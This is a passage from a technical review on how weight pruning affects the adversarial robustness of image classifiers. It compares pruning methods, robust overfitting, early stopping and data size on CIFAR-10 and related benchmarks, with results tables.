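On CIFAR-10, networks with individual weights pruned were less robust than the dense network in 29 of 30 comparisons, which covered five methods, two networks and three sparsities. The exception was HYDRA on VGG-16 at 90% sparsity, which gained one point. Some of the lost robustness may have been traded for accuracy on unchanged images. HARP's sparse ResNet-18 networks, for example, were about 2 points more accurate on those images than the dense one. On SVHN, the pruned network was more robust in 6 of 23 comparisons, by up to 3.9 points, but several methods had trouble training on that dataset.

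The retest also lowered many published figures for robust accuracy, which was 1.7 to 6.4 points lower under AutoAttack than the original papers had reported under projected gradient descent at similar sparsities. Sehwag and colleagues found that AutoAttack lowered the measured accuracy of a dense VGG-16 by 3.6 points and that of a 95% sparse one by about as much, so these drops don't mean that pruned networks only look robust because attacks fail on them.

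*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) reviews work in which subnetworks up to about 96% sparse beat the full network under attack, as well as work that finds robust subnetworks in untrained networks. But when Piras and colleagues tested one of the methods for untrained networks on CIFAR-10, its ResNet-18 subnetworks had only 14% to 17% robust accuracy. They note that they fell about 15 points short of the method's original results, so these figures may understate what it can do.

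How a method distributes zeros across layers matters as much as how it scores the weights. With plain magnitude pruning at 99% sparsity, ResNet-18 had 30.0% robust accuracy. A rule that takes little compute and gives each layer its own sparsity raised this to 37.0%, about the same as RADMM. HARP and Flying Bird, which both adapt each layer's sparsity during training, were the only methods above 40% at this sparsity on both networks.

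*S2AP* (2025) improves the masks further by looking for importance scores that can change slightly without doing much harm. This raises the robust accuracy of existing pruning methods by up to 2 points, and it also works on transformers, which earlier work on adversarial pruning had not covered. But the gain is over other pruned networks, and 2 more points would still leave most of the sparse networks in the table above with lower robust accuracy than their dense originals.

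### Robust overfitting and early stopping

In ordinary deep learning, longer training often does little harm to test accuracy, even after a network fits its training data almost perfectly. But in adversarial training, robust test accuracy often declines late in training. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) showed that this robust overfitting is common and that early stopping, which means using the network from an earlier point in training, is a simple and effective remedy. For one CIFAR-10 network trained against Euclidean attacks, it cut the robust test error from 31.1% to 28.4%. With early stopping, plain adversarial training matched the best methods of its day.

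Chen and colleagues tested whether sparsity is another remedy. They used plain adversarial training at ε = 8/255 for 200 epochs, held out a tenth of the training images for validation, and reported two versions of each network. The "best" version comes from the epoch with the highest robust validation accuracy, which amounts to early stopping, and the "final" version comes from the end of training. The table shows robust accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of projected gradient descent. The last column gives the gap to the final test accuracy.

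| Network | Best, test | Final, test | Gap | Final, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 51.1% | 43.6% | 38.8 | 82.4% |
| Flying Bird+, 80% sparse | 51.7% | 47.5% | 23.9 | 71.4% |
| Flying Bird+, 90% sparse | 50.9% | 49.3% | 15.2 | 64.4% |
| Random pruning, 90% sparse | 47.1% | 45.0% | 15.1 | 60.1% |
| Small dense network, 10% of the weights | 46.8% | 45.5% | 13.9 | 59.3% |

(Chen and colleagues don't state which version the gap refers to, but it must be the final one. For their largest dense network, adding the gap to the best test accuracy would give a training accuracy of 107%.)

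At 90% sparsity, Flying Bird+ cut the gap between training and test accuracy by 23.7 points, 5.7 from higher test accuracy and 18.0 from lower training accuracy. Lower training accuracy isn't necessarily bad, since the dense network may have gained its extra accuracy by memorizing images. But the gap is a poor measure of robustness, because the small dense network had the smallest gap in the table and its best test accuracy was the lowest.

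Early stopping improved test accuracy more than sparsity did. It raised the dense network's accuracy from 43.6% to 51.1%, while 90% sparsity without early stopping raised it to 49.3%. With early stopping, the sparse and dense networks were within a point of each other. Under AutoAttack, the best dense network had 47.4% accuracy, compared with 47.1% for Flying Bird+ at 80% sparsity and 47.6% for plain Flying Bird. Sparsity thus mostly prevents a decline in accuracy that early stopping avoids without pruning, although early stopping needs held-out images to find the right epoch.

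The pattern was similar elsewhere. Each cell below gives the dense network first and then Flying Bird+ at 80% sparsity.

| Network and data | Best, test | Final, test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 26.9% → 26.7% | 19.6% → 23.4% | 54.6 → 20.1 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 20.8% → 20.4% | 15.8% → 19.1% | 36.8 → 13.2 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 48.3% → 48.3% | 42.7% → 45.2% | 28.0 → 17.8 |
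| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 22.8% → 22.9% | 18.1% → 19.0% | 63.2 → 34.6 |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 54.7% → 55.3% | 46.8% → 46.8% | 52.6 → 46.7 |

In WideResNet-34-10, the gap shrank by 5.9 points with no change in final test accuracy, so the whole reduction came from fitting the training images less well. At 90% sparsity, the gap shrank by up to 13.1 points, but final test accuracy rose by at most 0.1 points.

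Flying Bird+ also uses the gap to decide how many weights to remove, so the method partly aims for a small gap. This probably makes its networks sparser than stated. At a nominal 80% sparsity, its ResNet-18 needs half as much computation per CIFAR-10 image as the version that stays at 80%.

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Flying Bird+ cut the number of arithmetic operations in training by 84% at 80% sparsity and by 91% at 90%, with about the same savings when classifying new images. These counts assume that the hardware can skip zeros. Sparsity may also help when combined with other remedies. Chen and colleagues report extra robust accuracy from combining Flying Bird+ with two smoothing methods: training on another network's predictions and averaging the weights during training.

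### Larger networks and more images

Larger networks tend to be more robust, even when most of their weights are zero. With early stopping, Chen and colleagues' dense WideResNet-34-10 had 54.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 51.1% for the smaller ResNet-18. At 90% sparsity, the wide network still had 54.2%, with about 4.6 million nonzero weights, fewer than half of the dense ResNet-18's 11 million. Both networks learned from the same images. So for a given number of nonzero weights, a large sparse network can be much more robust than a small dense one, although here it was no more robust than the dense network of the same shape.

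Perhaps the findings on pruning and capacity seem to conflict because the number of weights is only a rough measure of capacity. A sparse version of a wide, deep network can keep many of the advantages of its width and depth. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, small dense networks lost more accuracy than carefully chosen sparse networks with the same number of weights.

More data also prevents robust overfitting, and it raises the best accuracy. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) added 20 million generated images to CIFAR-10. The best network then appeared at the end of training, whereas without the added images it had appeared before epoch 90 of 400, and early stopping made little difference. Bartoldson and colleagues later used 15 times as many generated images.

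The best pruned network in Piras and colleagues' CIFAR-10 benchmark had a robust accuracy of 46.5%, far below the 75.28% of the top model in Bunzel's comparison. The gap suggests that pruning has contributed little to progress on this dataset compared with extra data. It doesn't measure how much pruning lowers robustness, because the benchmark used small networks and only the standard training images.

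### Does a smaller gap mean fewer images?

Chen and colleagues' results illustrate why a smaller gap needn't mean that fewer images are enough. With 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images and early stopping, a dense ResNet-18 reached 51% robust accuracy, and so did Flying Bird+ at 80% sparsity. At 90% sparsity, Flying Bird+ fell just short of 51%, although its final gap was less than half as large as the dense network's. Testing whether sparse networks need fewer images would require training both kinds of network on, say, 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 images and comparing how many each needs to reach 51%.

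The small gains in best accuracy suggest that pruning saves little data, if any, on the full dataset. Prach and Lampert measured a gain of about 5 points per doubling of the data for Euclidean attacks. At that rate, the 0.6-point gain from 80% sparsity would match the gain from about 9% more images. The benefit could be larger with fewer images, where dense networks overfit more.

Chen and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Piras and colleagues each trained the dense and sparse networks in these comparisons on one fixed set of images per dataset. Sehwag and colleagues come closest to varying both sparsity and data, though not by design. They pruned VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 in two separate experiments, one with 500,000 extra images and the other apparently with only the standard 50,000.

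| Training | Dense | 90% sparse | 95% sparse | 99% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparently standard images only | 44.2% | 45.1% | 44.7% | 37.9% |
| With 500,000 extra images | 51.9% | 49.5% | 48.7% | 41.7% |
| Difference | 7.7 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 3.8 |

Pruning to 90% sparsity raised robust accuracy by 0.9 points with the standard images but lowered it by 2.4 points with the extra images. The dense network gained almost twice as much as the sparse ones from the change in training. These results would be expected if sparsity prevents overfitting when data are limited but hinders learning when data are plentiful. However, the two experiments also used different adversarial training methods, and the better method might suit dense networks more. The comparison is therefore only suggestive, and two data sizes are too few to show how many images each network needs to reach the same accuracy.

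Finding a good mask takes data too. Sehwag and colleagues varied the number of images they used to learn the importance scores for a 99% sparse VGG-16, from ten up to the full training set. Below about 5,000 images, the learned mask was little better than one from magnitude pruning. Above that, robust accuracy rose substantially. All the networks used the full dataset before and after this step, so the experiment doesn't show how many images a sparse network needs in total. It does show that a learner with little data may not find the mask that would make sparsity worthwhile, much as a sparse linear learner needs examples to find out which coordinates matter.
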